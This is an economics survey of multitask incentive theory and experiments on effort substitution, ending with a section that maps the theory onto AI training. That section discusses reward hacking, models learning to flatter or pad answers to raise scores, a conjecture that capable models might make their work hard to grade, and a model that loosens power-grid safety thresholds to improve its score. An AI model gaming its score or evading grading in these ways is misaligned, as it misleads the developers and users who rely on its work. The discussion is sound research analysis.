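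Both findings fit Proposition 2, though the first also fits the argument about forbidding activities, since a manufacturer can more easily stop its own employees from selling other firms' products. According to a rival theory, firms employ people when the work requires investments, such as special training, that would be worth less elsewhere. Holmström and Milgrom report that variables measuring such investments were mostly insignificant. But *Integration of the Sales Force* (Anderson and Schmittlein, 1984), one of the two studies they cite, found that these investments were also associated with in-house selling, both alone and in combination with difficult measurement. The evidence therefore supports the measurement explanation without ruling out its rival.

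### Adding a measure

A more direct remedy is to measure the neglected work. In the salesperson example, a rough customer survey raised the joint surplus from 0.667 to 0.92, because advice was the only task the firm had not been measuring. Most jobs have more than two tasks, so a new measure may draw effort away from tasks the firm still cannot measure.

Suppose the firm starts recording how quickly its salespeople answer customers. If an extra unit of speed is worth $30 but displaces careful advice worth $40, the firm should leave the new measure out of the pay formula unless it can protect the advice.

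A firm can also multiply two scores instead of adding them. A poor result on one task then reduces the reward for the other, which discourages people from concentrating on a single task. In the study of the microfinance lender, multiplication reduced harmful specialization among salespeople who were good at finding borrowers, but it worsened the performance of those who were good at collecting repayments.

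*The Performance Measurement Trap* (Kuksov and Villas-Boas, 2019) shows why a firm may be unable to ignore a measure that would do no harm if ignored. In the model, a firm wants its salespeople to divide their effort well and also wants to keep the most able of them. Once the results are in, the firm has good reason to try hard to keep those who appear most able, for instance by offering them a raise. Salespeople who expect this will shift their effort toward whatever makes them look able, even if their contract pays nothing for it.

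The firm would be better off if it could promise in advance not to pursue the high scorers, but in the model no contract can hold it to that promise. Productivity, profit and total welfare can then all be lower than if the firm had never introduced the measure. So incentives are not always weak under a fixed wage, because employees also care about how their results will affect the firm's later offers to them.

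### Judging the job as a whole

Supervisors often know who gives good advice, even when they could not prove it in court. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, study bonuses based on such judgments. One of their cases is Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, where about half of workers' pay came from piece rates and the other half from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Workers earned about twice the average for manufacturing, and productivity was more than twice the industry average.

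A court cannot enforce a bonus for cooperation. At the end of the year, the firm could save money by falsely telling a good worker that they had done badly. What may stop it is the prospect of losing the workers' trust, and with it the extra profit that their trust makes possible. Economists call an agreement that rests on future dealings in this way a relational contract. The firm will keep its promise if

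bonus ≤ (profit per period with trust − profit per period without trust) / i

where i is the interest rate per period at which the firm discounts future profits. The right-hand side is the present value of everything the firm would lose by breaking its word.

In a numerical illustration by Baker and colleagues, the ideal bonus is 1. At an interest rate of 5 percent, workers can trust the firm to pay it. At 7 percent they can trust it to pay at most 0.89, and at 10 percent no promise of a bonus is credible. A fall in expected profits also reduces the bonus that workers can trust the firm to pay. Baker and colleagues use this to explain why IBM, as the prospects of its mainframe business worsened in the early 1990s, abandoned its policy of lifetime employment and began to judge its business units by figures such as revenue and profit.

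An accurate objective measure can also undermine a subjective bonus. After a broken promise, workers may refuse to trust the firm's judgment again but still accept a contract that pays for measured results. The better the measure, the less the firm loses by breaking its promise. With an interest rate of 8 percent and the other numbers unchanged, a subjective bonus alone yields a profit of about 0.056 per period, close to the maximum of 0.063. If the firm then acquires an objective measure that would yield 0.023 by itself, workers can no longer trust the firm to pay any subjective bonus. Its profit falls to 0.023, although it has more information than before.

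The effect reverses when the objective measure is too poor to keep the firm in business by itself. The firm would then have to close if it broke its promise to pay a subjective bonus. A small reward on the measure raises the profit it would lose by closing, so it can credibly promise a larger subjective bonus. In some cases, neither kind of bonus works alone but the two work together. Baker and colleagues suggest that Lincoln's piece rates supported its year-end bonus in a similar way, by making the workers so productive that the firm would have lost too much profit if they stopped trusting it.

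Later work has qualified these results. Zábojník (2010) shows that subjective pay can work even in a relationship with a fixed end if the model includes the feedback that evaluations give employees. Ishihara (2019), in *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts*, finds that when a principal combines promises with explicit incentives, it may be better to separate the tasks no matter how much the parties value the future.

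Supervisors also make mistakes and have favorites. Employees who suspect a bias can concentrate on pleasing the supervisor, even when that doesn't help the firm, so a subjective rating can be a distorted measure too. In the model of Baker and colleagues, when ratings are less accurate, the best contract has a smaller subjective bonus and a larger objective one.

### What weak incentives cost

When these remedies are unavailable or too expensive, the principal has to use a weak reward and accept less effort. In the salesperson example, a fixed wage produces half as much total effort as the full commission.

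Weak incentives for managers can also make their staff more expensive. The salaried manager of a company-owned restaurant gains less than a franchisee from supervising employees closely. Krueger (1991), in *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, found that company-owned fast-food restaurants paid their assistant and shift managers about 9 percent more than franchised ones, and their full-time crew about 2 percent more. Pay also rose faster with length of service at the company-owned restaurants. The companies probably used higher pay and the prospect of raises to motivate employees whom managers supervised less closely.

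A weak reward also gives an agent less reason to act on what they know. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, the manager privately learns which activity is currently more productive. Stronger incentives encourage the manager to depart further from their usual allocation and move more resources to that activity.

The most productive workers lose the most from weak rewards. Imagine a second salesperson who makes two sales for every unit of effort, while the first makes one. On a fixed wage the two are equally well off. After allowing for the burden of the work, the more productive one is better off by 0.33 at a commission of 0.5 and by 1.5 at a commission of 1. Piece rates drew more productive people to the car-glass company, and a firm with weak rewards loses most of that advantage in attracting them.

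A commission of 0.5 does not keep the abler person giving advice either. Each unit of effort on selling earns them twice as much, so they give no advice, and the joint surplus from their work is 1.5. The firm could raise the surplus to 2 by paying this person the full commission and leaving the advising to others.

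## Do people neglect unmeasured work when measured work is rewarded?

The argument for weak rewards is that rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, so the employer would do better with a weaker reward. Researchers have tested many times whether effort shifts, but they have seldom compared an employer's profits under strong and weak rewards.

Even the shift in effort is hard to observe. To find out whether quality fell, a researcher needs a record of quality, which the employer can usually see too. Workers who know this have a reason to keep quality up even if their pay does not depend on it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, point out that installers at the car-glass company with piece rates had to redo defective windshields at their own cost. In their experiment, they avoided the problem by measuring quality in secret.

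### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Between 2009 and 2012, Hong and colleagues ran nine sessions in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product and counted each worker's defects hour by hour. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

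A session usually lasted three days. After a baseline round, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The target was on average 24 percent above normal output, and the bonus added about 40 percent to base pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised output by 16 percent and the defect rate by 72 percent. Defects were rare, so the 72 percent figure needs some care. On average, workers made 1.2 percent of the possible defects after the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent under the bonus. That is a rise of about a third, and a difference that large would appear about 6 times in 100 by chance alone.

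The 72 percent estimate comes from a statistical model that follows each worker over time and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. Zero has no logarithm, and workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers added a tiny amount to every observation. This common fix can greatly change the estimated percentage. Hong and colleagues report that their results do not depend on the amount they added, and that using the defect rate itself leads to the same conclusion. So the evidence that defects rose is stronger than the evidence on how much they rose.

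Hong and colleagues doubt that working faster made mistakes unavoidable, because the encouraging letter raised output by about 9 percent over the baseline and, in the same statistical model, did not raise the defect rate. On this view, the workers could have produced somewhat more with the same care, but the bonus led them to choose speed over care. The simple averages support this less clearly, since defects rose from 0.9 percent in the baseline to 1.2 percent after the letter.

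### Why quality fell only among workers on a flat wage

Three of the factories normally paid an hourly wage and two paid piece rates. Among workers on an hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percent and nearly doubled the defect rate. Among those on piece rates, it raised output by less than 4 percent and had no statistically significant effect on defects.

Hong and colleagues explain the difference by how hard people were already working. Someone on a piece rate already has a reason to work fast. Their factory model assumes that the burden of extra speed rises faster and faster, so the same bonus gets less extra speed from a fast worker than from a slow one, and displaces less care. In the salesperson example, the burden of extra selling rises at a steady pace, so a given increase in the commission displaces the same amount of advice whatever the commission was before.

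Despite this result, the ordinary piece rate may have lowered quality before any bonus was offered, since in the same model a worker on a piece rate takes less care than one on a flat wage. The experiment cannot test this because the two groups did different work.

The factories, not the researchers, had decided which workers got which kind of pay. Hong and colleagues chose simple supporting jobs, such as packaging, and argue that people were unlikely to have picked these jobs because of how they were paid. But other differences between the factories could explain part of the contrast. The bonus also lasted only about a day, and workers probably saw it as a one-time opportunity, so the experiment cannot show what a permanent bonus would do.

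In the 2013 version of the paper, Hong and colleagues compared the bonus with the baseline instead of the encouraging letter, which gives a larger effect on output (26 percent) and a smaller one on defects (61 percent). They also wrote that the bonus did not affect the quality of piece-rate workers' output, whereas in the published 2018 version they say only that the loss of quality was not statistically significant for that group. The later wording is more careful, because the bonus hardly changed how much these workers produced and so gave them little reason to neglect quality.

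### A piece rate that seemed to improve quality

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found something quite different among temporary workers in the United States who packed fundraising letters for two days in 2009 or 2010. One group of 35 earned a flat $9 an hour. Another group of 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, or about $10.60 an hour in total. The researchers raised the hourly pay by 25 cents in the second year. According to the simple theory, the second group should have packed more envelopes and made more mistakes.

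The piece-rate group packed slightly fewer envelopes than the flat-wage group, 13 an hour against 14, a difference that could easily be chance. They also made fewer mistakes, most clearly in a tedious task that involved looking up addresses in a long list. The researchers collected this paperwork only at the end of the day, which suggested to the workers that nobody would check it as closely as the number of envelopes. Workers on the flat wage made 0.49 errors per envelope in this task, and those on the piece rate made 0.20.

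The piece-rate group also made fewer serious errors, such as putting one household's letter in another's envelope. They made 0.003 per envelope, compared with 0.034 for the flat-wage group. But this result is fragile, because in a later comparison that included some of the same people, workers on the flat wage made only 0.005 serious errors per envelope.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers were unsure how closely the employer was watching them. Counting each person's envelopes takes effort, so an employer who pays per envelope is probably good at keeping track of work, and may be good at catching mistakes too. A worker who reasons this way will take more care under a piece rate, even though the piece rate rewards only quantity.

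They tested this explanation in a laboratory with students from the University of California, San Diego. Some managers always detected poor quality and could fine the worker for it, while others never detected it. Workers did not know which kind of manager they had. They chose a level of 1 or 2 for quantity and another for quality. When a computer chose the form of pay at random, workers could learn nothing about the manager from being offered a piece rate. Average quality was then lower under the piece rate (1.2) than under flat pay (1.5), as Holmström and Milgrom would predict.

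When the managers themselves chose the form of pay, the result reversed. Managers who could detect poor quality chose the piece rate 72 percent of the time, and the others almost never did. Average quality was now 1.8 under the piece rate and 1.3 under flat pay. (These figures come from the sessions in which people stayed in one role throughout. Sessions in which they switched roles gave much the same result.)

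The envelope packers on the piece rate might also have worked more carefully out of gratitude, since they earned more. To check this, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues hired other workers at an advertised wage of between $9 and $18 an hour and then paid them $18. These workers packed about as many envelopes as a group paid $9 and made about as many packing errors. They made somewhat fewer errors in the paperwork, but the difference could be due to chance. Gratitude therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the original result.

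The field experiment is weaker evidence against effort substitution than it first appears. The piece rate did not lead people to pack more envelopes, so there was no extra packing that could have made them less careful. The lack of extra output also contradicts the model of Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, which predicts that both quantity and quality should rise. The workers had another reason to be careful, because the temporary employment agency could offer or deny them future jobs.

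The factory workers had learned from experience that nobody traced defects to individuals, but the temporary workers who packed envelopes had no such experience. If Al-Ubaydli and colleagues are right, a new employee might respond to a piece rate by working carefully, then grow careless after discovering that nobody checks. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

### Unrewarded work that other people can see

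Other evidence also suggests that people are less likely to neglect unrewarded work if somebody can see it. Hossain and List had earlier offered quantity bonuses in one of the same Chinese factories, but for tasks where managers could observe quality, and they found no loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees of an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. Their reports to the articles' authors, who did not know the referees' names, became slightly shorter.

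Holmström and Milgrom began with a dispute over teacher pay, and experiments in schools bear on it. According to Hong and colleagues, rewards for teachers in Kenya and India improved students' results on the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. This supports the case for performance pay, but because researchers could measure even the unrewarded outcomes, the experiments provide little evidence about qualities that no test covers, such as curiosity.

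Fryer and Holden gave cash rewards to students, parents and teachers in fifty Houston public schools. According to Hong and colleagues, the rewards had harmful side effects on low-achieving students but not on high-achieving ones. Effort substitution is one possible reason, and discouragement is another. In the model in *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, people who try harder for a reward may discover that they are less able than they had thought, and then give up. A discouraged student might do less unrewarded work even if the rewarded work left time for it.

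Hong and colleagues conclude that an employer who cannot pay for some part of a job should try to observe it, and perhaps publicize the results. Whether this is good advice depends on what the employer observes. *Missing the forest for the trees* (Dadon and Zultan, 2023) shows that letting a manager see a count of completed work can distort effort, even if nobody has promised to pay based on the count.

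In a laboratory experiment with 166 students, half were managers and half were workers. Workers had a minute per round to add up sets of three two-digit numbers, and only correct answers earned the manager money. The manager then saw a score and decided how large a bonus to give. Half the time the score was the number of correct answers, and otherwise it was a random number between 1 and a ceiling. In one version the ceiling was the total number of answers, right or wrong, so a worker could raise the likely score by typing in nonsense. In the other version it was always 7.

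When workers could raise their score by submitting nonsense, they submitted about 9.4 answers per round instead of 6.3, but about 4.2 were correct instead of 4.6. They skipped more problems and paid less attention to whether those problems were hard. The number of correct answers fell slightly, probably because typing a random answer takes only about two seconds.

The order of the two versions also mattered. Workers who began with the score they could inflate gave more correct answers once the researchers replaced it. Workers who switched the other way submitted more answers, but the number of correct ones did not fall significantly. Removing a bad measure may therefore help more than introducing one hurts, though a series of one-minute sums is weak evidence for advising employers.

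### Supervisors' judgment in a bank

Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, studied an experiment by a German retail bank. Branch managers had previously divided a bonus pool among their employees using their own judgment. In some branches, the bank gave managers objective figures for each employee's contribution to profit across its main products and told them to base the bonuses on these figures.

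In the larger branches, profits rose by more than 5 percent. Manthei and Sliwka explain this with a model in which supervisors have limited time and give most of their attention to the most profitable products. Employees then concentrate on those products, partly because their supervisor is more likely to notice those sales. When supervisors have full figures, every sale counts, and incentives strengthen most where one manager has many people to watch.

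In the small branches, where every employee sold every product, employees moved effort from the bank's core products to less important ones, and sales of the core products fell significantly. According to Dadon and Zultan, these branches sold more investment products but fewer loans, which were more profitable. The new figures shifted effort, as multitask theory predicts, but whether the shift benefited the bank depended on the branch.

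Employees also appear to have postponed sales until they could get credit for them. After the bank announced the new system, they arranged more appointments with customers, but profits rose only once the individual figures began to count. Similarly, the software salespeople closed their deals on the last day of the quarter.

### Neglect within the rewarded task

Most of these experiments divide a job into a rewarded part and an unrewarded part, but real jobs are often more complicated. University professors, whom De Philippis (2021) studied, divide their time between research and several kinds of teaching. In customer service, even two cases in the same category may require very different amounts of work.

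*When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (2026) describes a six-week field experiment in the live-chat service of one of the world's hundred largest companies. Employees handled several randomly assigned cases at once. The company offered them a bonus for resolving cases it had classified as difficult, but not for resolving easy ones.

On average, the bonus raised customer satisfaction with difficult cases by 5.8 percent and made customers less likely to come back with the same problem. But satisfaction with the hardest of these cases fell by 24.3 percent, even though they qualified for the bonus. Satisfaction with easy cases, which did not qualify, rose by 8.5 percent, and repeat contacts for those cases fell by 6.7 percent.

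In these last two results, employees seem to have judged each case by their chance of earning the bonus. When a case is unlikely to be resolved however hard an employee tries, another ten minutes on it adds almost nothing to expected pay, whatever category the company has put it in. A simple division into rewarded and unrewarded tasks would therefore predict neither result. More able employees and those with heavier workloads sorted their cases by this chance more sharply.

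The improvement in the easy cases is harder to explain. Employees may have dealt with them quickly and well to free time for cases that paid a bonus. The tasks would then be complements, which would fit multitask theory. The experiment does show that an average can hide neglect. A company that looked only at average satisfaction across all difficult cases would have concluded that the bonus had improved its service in those cases.

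Some bonuses affect behavior less. Clemens and Sauermann (2025), in *Making the right call*, found that a generous individual bonus did not change workers' performance on average. In an earlier version (2023), they reported only weak evidence that rewarding service quality made people work more slowly, and only among the highly skilled. This fits the pattern among the piece-rate workers in China and the envelope packers. If a reward does not increase measured work, there is little reason to expect it to reduce unmeasured work.

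### Reviews of many experiments

Meta-analyses disagree about how financial rewards affect quality. Jenkins and colleagues (1998) reviewed 47 studies and found that rewards had a clear positive correlation with the quantity of work (0.34) but almost none with its quality (0.08). Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, reviewed 146 studies with almost 32,000 participants and found that individual rewards improved quality (by 0.39 standard deviations) more than quantity (by 0.28).

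Neither result is much evidence for or against multitask theory, because the theory predicts that quality will improve when an employer pays for it. An average over all kinds of reward cannot show whether paying for quantity harms quality. A useful review would include only studies that rewarded one part of a job and measured another, and would separate jobs by whether the employer could see the unrewarded part.

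Laboratory experiments that separate the tasks mostly find that effort shifts toward the rewarded one. Dadon and Zultan cite a study in which participants earned money for every sum they submitted and extra for correct ones. When the extra payment rose, participants gave more correct answers but fewer answers in total. In another study, people rewarded for an unproductive investment made more of it and less of a productive one.

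### Would weaker rewards have been better?

A fall in quality does not by itself mean that an employer should weaken the reward. In the Chinese factories, output minus defects still rose under the bonus. Hong and colleagues did not try to work out whether the bonus was profitable.

Whether the employer gains from the bonus depends on how much a defect costs and how many chances for a defect each unit offers. Suppose each unit offers one. At the average rates in the experiment, a group that makes 100 units with 1.2 defects after the encouraging letter would make roughly 116 units with 1.9 defects under the bonus. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the employer would lose only if a defect cost more than about 25 times what a unit is worth. If each unit offers five chances, as when a worker assembles, labels and packs an alarm, the threshold falls to about five times. A defect that stops the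 alarm from going off might cost that much, but a badly folded instruction sheet would not.

The bonus added about 40 percent to base pay and raised output by 16 percent, so the labor cost of each unit rose by roughly a fifth, before counting any defects. The researchers had set the bonus high to make sure that people responded, and a smaller one might have been worth its cost. The experiment supports the claim that effort shifts toward measured work, but it doesn't show whether a fixed wage would have been more profitable.

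Nuño-Ledesma (2025), in *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts*, tested the effect on profit more directly. Laboratory participants chose their effort under contracts whose rewards were as strong as theory recommends, too strong or too weak. When the measure was poorly aligned with what the principal valued, strong rewards increased effort but reduced the principal's profit, as the theory predicts. When the measure was well aligned, rewards weaker than the theory recommends did less harm than expected.

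This suggests one reason why weak incentives are so common. If setting rewards too weak costs employers little, they are under little pressure to strengthen them. But that finding applies to good measures. It does not show that weak rewards cost little in jobs where the measure misses much of what matters, and multitask theory is most concerned with those jobs.

In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt let principals choose between a piece rate for one task and an alternative from the last section, a voluntary bonus decided after seeing the agent's work on both tasks. Almost all agents on a piece rate concentrated on the paid task and neglected the other. Under the voluntary bonus, many principals generously rewarded high effort on both tasks. Agents expected this and worked hard on both, and most principals chose the bonus.

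If everyone cared only about money, principals would have kept the bonus for themselves and agents would have expected them to. Fehr and Schmidt therefore attribute the result to people's sense of fairness. The experiment is strong evidence against a piece rate on one of two tasks, but the contract that did better was not a weak incentive, since it rewarded agents well according to the principal's judgment of the whole job. Employers can't use such a contract if their supervisors can't see the second task.

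Some evidence also supports splitting the job between people. In the experiment in *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011), working on one task made success in the other less likely. Participants put effort into both tasks significantly less often when one person was responsible for both than when two people had one each.

Corgnet, Gómez-Miñambres and Hernán-Gonzalez (2016), in *Goal Setting in the Principal-Agent Model*, let principals set goals that had no effect on pay. Principals who could set goals chose weaker financial incentives, yet their agents performed better. The experiment suggests that employers with weak financial incentives can get people to work hard in other ways. It does not show that weakening a reward helps by itself, because these principals could also set goals.

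Researchers in a laboratory can calculate which contract earns the principal the most because they set the value of each task in advance. An employer who cannot measure good advice or careful assembly usually does not know how much a bonus has reduced it, or what the loss will cost.

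## Does the theory hold when the agent is an AI system?

A developer who trains an AI model to raise a score is much like a school that pays teachers for test results, because the score covers only part of what the developer wants. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that a designer cannot write down a complete objective for a machine, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every situation. Employment contracts still work reasonably well because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps, and a machine would need some substitute for these.

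Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled a machine whose objective covers only some of the things its owner values. If everything the owner values draws on the same limited resources, the machine eventually sacrifices the things its objective leaves out, and the owner can end up worse off than at the start.

### From pay to training

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it answers many questions and a grader scores each answer. The training procedure then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks results, an AI model that follows a checklist, or a reward model, which is an AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The terms of the 1991 theory carry over as follows.

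| In employment | In training |
|---|---|
| Principal | The developer |
| Agent | The model in training |
| Measured result | The training score |
| Unmeasured task | Qualities of an answer that the score leaves out |
| Reward rate | Optimization pressure |
| Intrinsic motivation | Good tendencies that the model has regardless of the score |

Optimization pressure can even have a number, like a commission rate. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

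average score − c × distance from the starting model

The distance, called the KL divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities of giving each answer have changed. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/c) and rescales the results to add up to one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call 1/c the reward strength. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling every score, just as doubling a commission rate doubles the pay for every sale.

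Other parts of the 1991 model, such as the agent's dislike of risk, have no clear counterpart in AI training. Training raises the average score, so there is no risk premium, and the denominator in the formula for the best reward rate becomes one. Random errors in grading may still slow learning. The trade-off between effort and risk, which is the classic reason for weak incentives, disappears, but distortion and competition between tasks remain.

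A model also earns no wage and cannot quit, so the developer, unlike the salesperson's firm, does not have to compensate it for the burden of the work. The developer only has to weigh the value of the model's work against the cost of producing it.

Training also doesn't require a dislike of effort. A model's tasks compete because they share limits, such as the length of an answer, the available computing power, or what the model can learn, whereas the salesperson's tasks compete because work becomes more tiring.

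Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) model this kind of competition in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*. Each copy of an AI model maximizes its reward within a computing budget and under constraints that link the qualities of its output. For example, it may be unable to avoid false statements without doing worse in other ways. In their model, a larger budget yields more output but does not widen the range of mixes of qualities that the designer can obtain from one copy. Giving several copies different instructions and combining their outputs sometimes widens that range, much as an employer can split a job between two workers.

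### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang translate the 1991 theory most directly. They start from five axioms:

- An answer has at least two qualities that matter, such as accuracy and clarity.
- The grading covers fewer qualities than matter.
- The model responds to the grading. Otherwise training would have no effect.
- The model has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities.
- When the model can use several tools, the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the number of pairs of tools.

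The main result uses only the first four. Suppose a unit of quality i is worth wᵢ to the developer, and more effort on a quality always improves it, but by less and less. The model then divides its effort as if it gave the qualities these weights:

scored quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unscored quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the score, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the score drives the model's behavior. At λ = 0 the model would pursue exactly what the developer wants, and at λ = 1 only the score. Wang and Huang claim only that a model's behavior fits such an objective, not that the model literally has one. They suggest estimating λ by comparing the model's behavior with and without grading. λ resembles a reward rate measured against intrinsic motivation, though a developer can influence it only indirectly.

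Dividing the model's weight on a quality by the quality's true worth gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index:

scored quality: Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ)

unscored quality: Dᵢ = 1 − λ

Every scored quality has a positive weight in the score, so the unscored ones have the lowest index. The proof shows that they therefore get too little effort. At the ideal division of effort, a little more effort is equally valuable to the developer on every quality, because otherwise the developer would gain if some effort moved from one quality to another. The model's own division meets the same condition, but with the model's weights in place of the true ones.

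The model puts less than the ideal effort into each unscored quality, as long as its division of effort and the ideal one both put some effort into every quality. Suppose it instead put at least the ideal amount into some unscored quality. Further effort on that quality would then bring no more improvement than at the ideal division. Because the model undervalues unscored qualities more than any others, it would choose this division only if it also put at least the ideal amount into every other unscored quality and more than the ideal amount into every scored one. Its total effort would then exceed the limit. Because only one division is ideal, the developer also gets less value than it could.

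For example, suppose an answer has three qualities that the developer values equally, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each would get a third of the effort. The score counts two of them at their true value and leaves out the third. The model divides its effort in proportion to the square of its weight on each quality. If λ is 0.5, the weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, their squares are 1, 1 and 0.25, and the shares of effort are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

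| λ | Effort on each scored quality | Effort on the unscored quality | Total value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 1.732 | none |
| 0.1 | 36% | 29% | 1.730 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 11% | 1.667 | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.5% | 1.481 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 1.414 | 18.4% |

At λ = 0.5 the unscored quality falls by 42 percent, but the total falls by less than 4 percent because the other two improve. If a good answer needed all three, and its value were, for instance, the product of the three qualities, the same division of effort would reduce that value by 23 percent.

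Wang and Huang argue that developers have an advantage over employers here, because they can often calculate from a reward model how much each quality of an answer raises its score. By comparing these figures with experts' or users' estimates of what each quality is truly worth, developers could predict which qualities a model will overdo. For example, if raters cannot tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the score will overvalue pleasing answers, and the model will learn to flatter. If longer answers score higher, the model will become long-winded.

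They also state that a scored quality gets too much effort if the score overvalues it and too little if the score undervalues it. This does not follow, because effort depends on how a quality's index compares with the others. If the score credited the two scored qualities at 90 percent of their true value, each would have an index of 0.95 but would still get too much effort, 44 percent instead of a third.

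### How much the proof establishes

The theorem guarantees some distortion, but the distortion can be small. When λ is 0.1, the loss in the example is about a tenth of 1 percent. A developer could reasonably ignore a defect of that size, even though Wang and Huang describe the gaming of scores as a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They suggest experiments on AI systems to test the model but do not report any.

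The model also doesn't help in choosing how weak to make the incentive, because the best λ is always zero. Total effort is fixed, so a lower λ moves effort toward the neglected quality without reducing the amount of work. In the salesperson example, by contrast, a fixed wage halved total effort. A best λ of zero follows from the assumption that any of the AI system's behavior not driven by the score already serves the developer's true aims, in the right proportions. Real AI systems start out quite differently, which is why developers train them.

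Another assumption is that effort on one quality does not improve another. But careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, in which case rewarding accuracy would also improve coherence. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, but argue that some neglect remains unless the unscored qualities track the scored ones perfectly. Weaker incentives may still be the wrong remedy for this neglect. In the salesperson example, when selling and advising helped each other, the salesperson gave less advice than was ideal, and a higher commission brought the amount closer to the ideal.

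Wang and Huang's claim about tools depends on their fifth axiom. If each tool has one quality and every pair of tools adds another, such as whether the model uses a search result correctly in a calculation, 10 tools involve 55 qualities and 100 tools involve 5,050. A developer who can check five qualities per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. But if each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of qualities grows no faster than the number of tools, and coverage need not fall.

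Lower coverage does not always mean a greater loss, although Wang and Huang treat it as proved that it does. Suppose an answer has 100 equally valued qualities and the score covers one of them at its true value. With λ at 0.5, the loss is about 0.5 percent, compared with 3.8 percent when the score covers two qualities out of three. If the score gave the one quality out of 100 a weight 100 times its true value, the loss would be about 80 percent. The weights in the score therefore matter as much as the number of qualities it covers.

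One might object that a single grader could judge a whole task, however many tools it involved. Wang and Huang reply that a single number gives feedback in only one dimension. But the score in their own model is also a single number, a weighted sum that rewards every quality included in it.

They present their last claim as a conjecture. They suggest that above some level of capability, a model would gain more by making its work hard to grade than by improving it, so a more capable model could be worse for the developer. The argument assumes that grading covers less of the work as models become more capable, and the proof is incomplete.

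That assumption has some support. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Overseers who read that reasoning may therefore miss more. But this doesn't show that a model would spend effort making itself harder to grade.

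### What weaker incentives mean in training

A developer can weaken the incentive by stopping training early, raising the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or capping the score. Each limits how far training can push the model toward a higher score.

The case for doing so is that a score is most reliable for answers like those used to design it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual pattern: as training continues, the score rises while true quality falls, especially if the reward model learned from few human judgments. The problem worsens as the model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds in a mathematical analysis that the harm from an imperfect score grows exponentially as the developer loosens the penalty.

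In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model optimization pressure explicitly. They imagine an AI system that runs a power grid's software and earns a higher score for fewer outages. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the system could raise its score by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective of this kind will do worse than an untrained one, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want.

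They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law", which says that even when the designer can supply very little information, there is some objective and some moderate level of pressure that does better than no training. This resembles the multitask result that the best reward rate often lies between zero and the full rate. But the theorem does not show how to find the right level. The proof of catastrophe also assumes that knowing how good outcomes are in one broad group gives no information about outcomes in another, whereas human preferences usually have more of a pattern.

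An incentive can also be too weak, leaving the faults of the starting model largely in place. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Wang and colleagues calculate that, at a reward strength of 1, training on these values raises the share of neutral answers only to 23 percent. Tripling the gap between the two rewards, which here amounts to tripling the reward strength, raises the share to 69 percent and the user's average benefit from 1.23 to 1.69.

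Their remedy is to cap the reward and choose the best scheme under the cap. That scheme gives the maximum reward to every answer better than a threshold and zero to every worse one. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting model delivers. The cap limits how far the model can move, while the sharp contrast in rewards helps overcome its initial bias. They tested the method by steering the output as the models generated text, without retraining them. Against each rival method, it won or tied in more than 66 percent of comparisons on average across the test settings, though the judge was another AI model, GPT-4.

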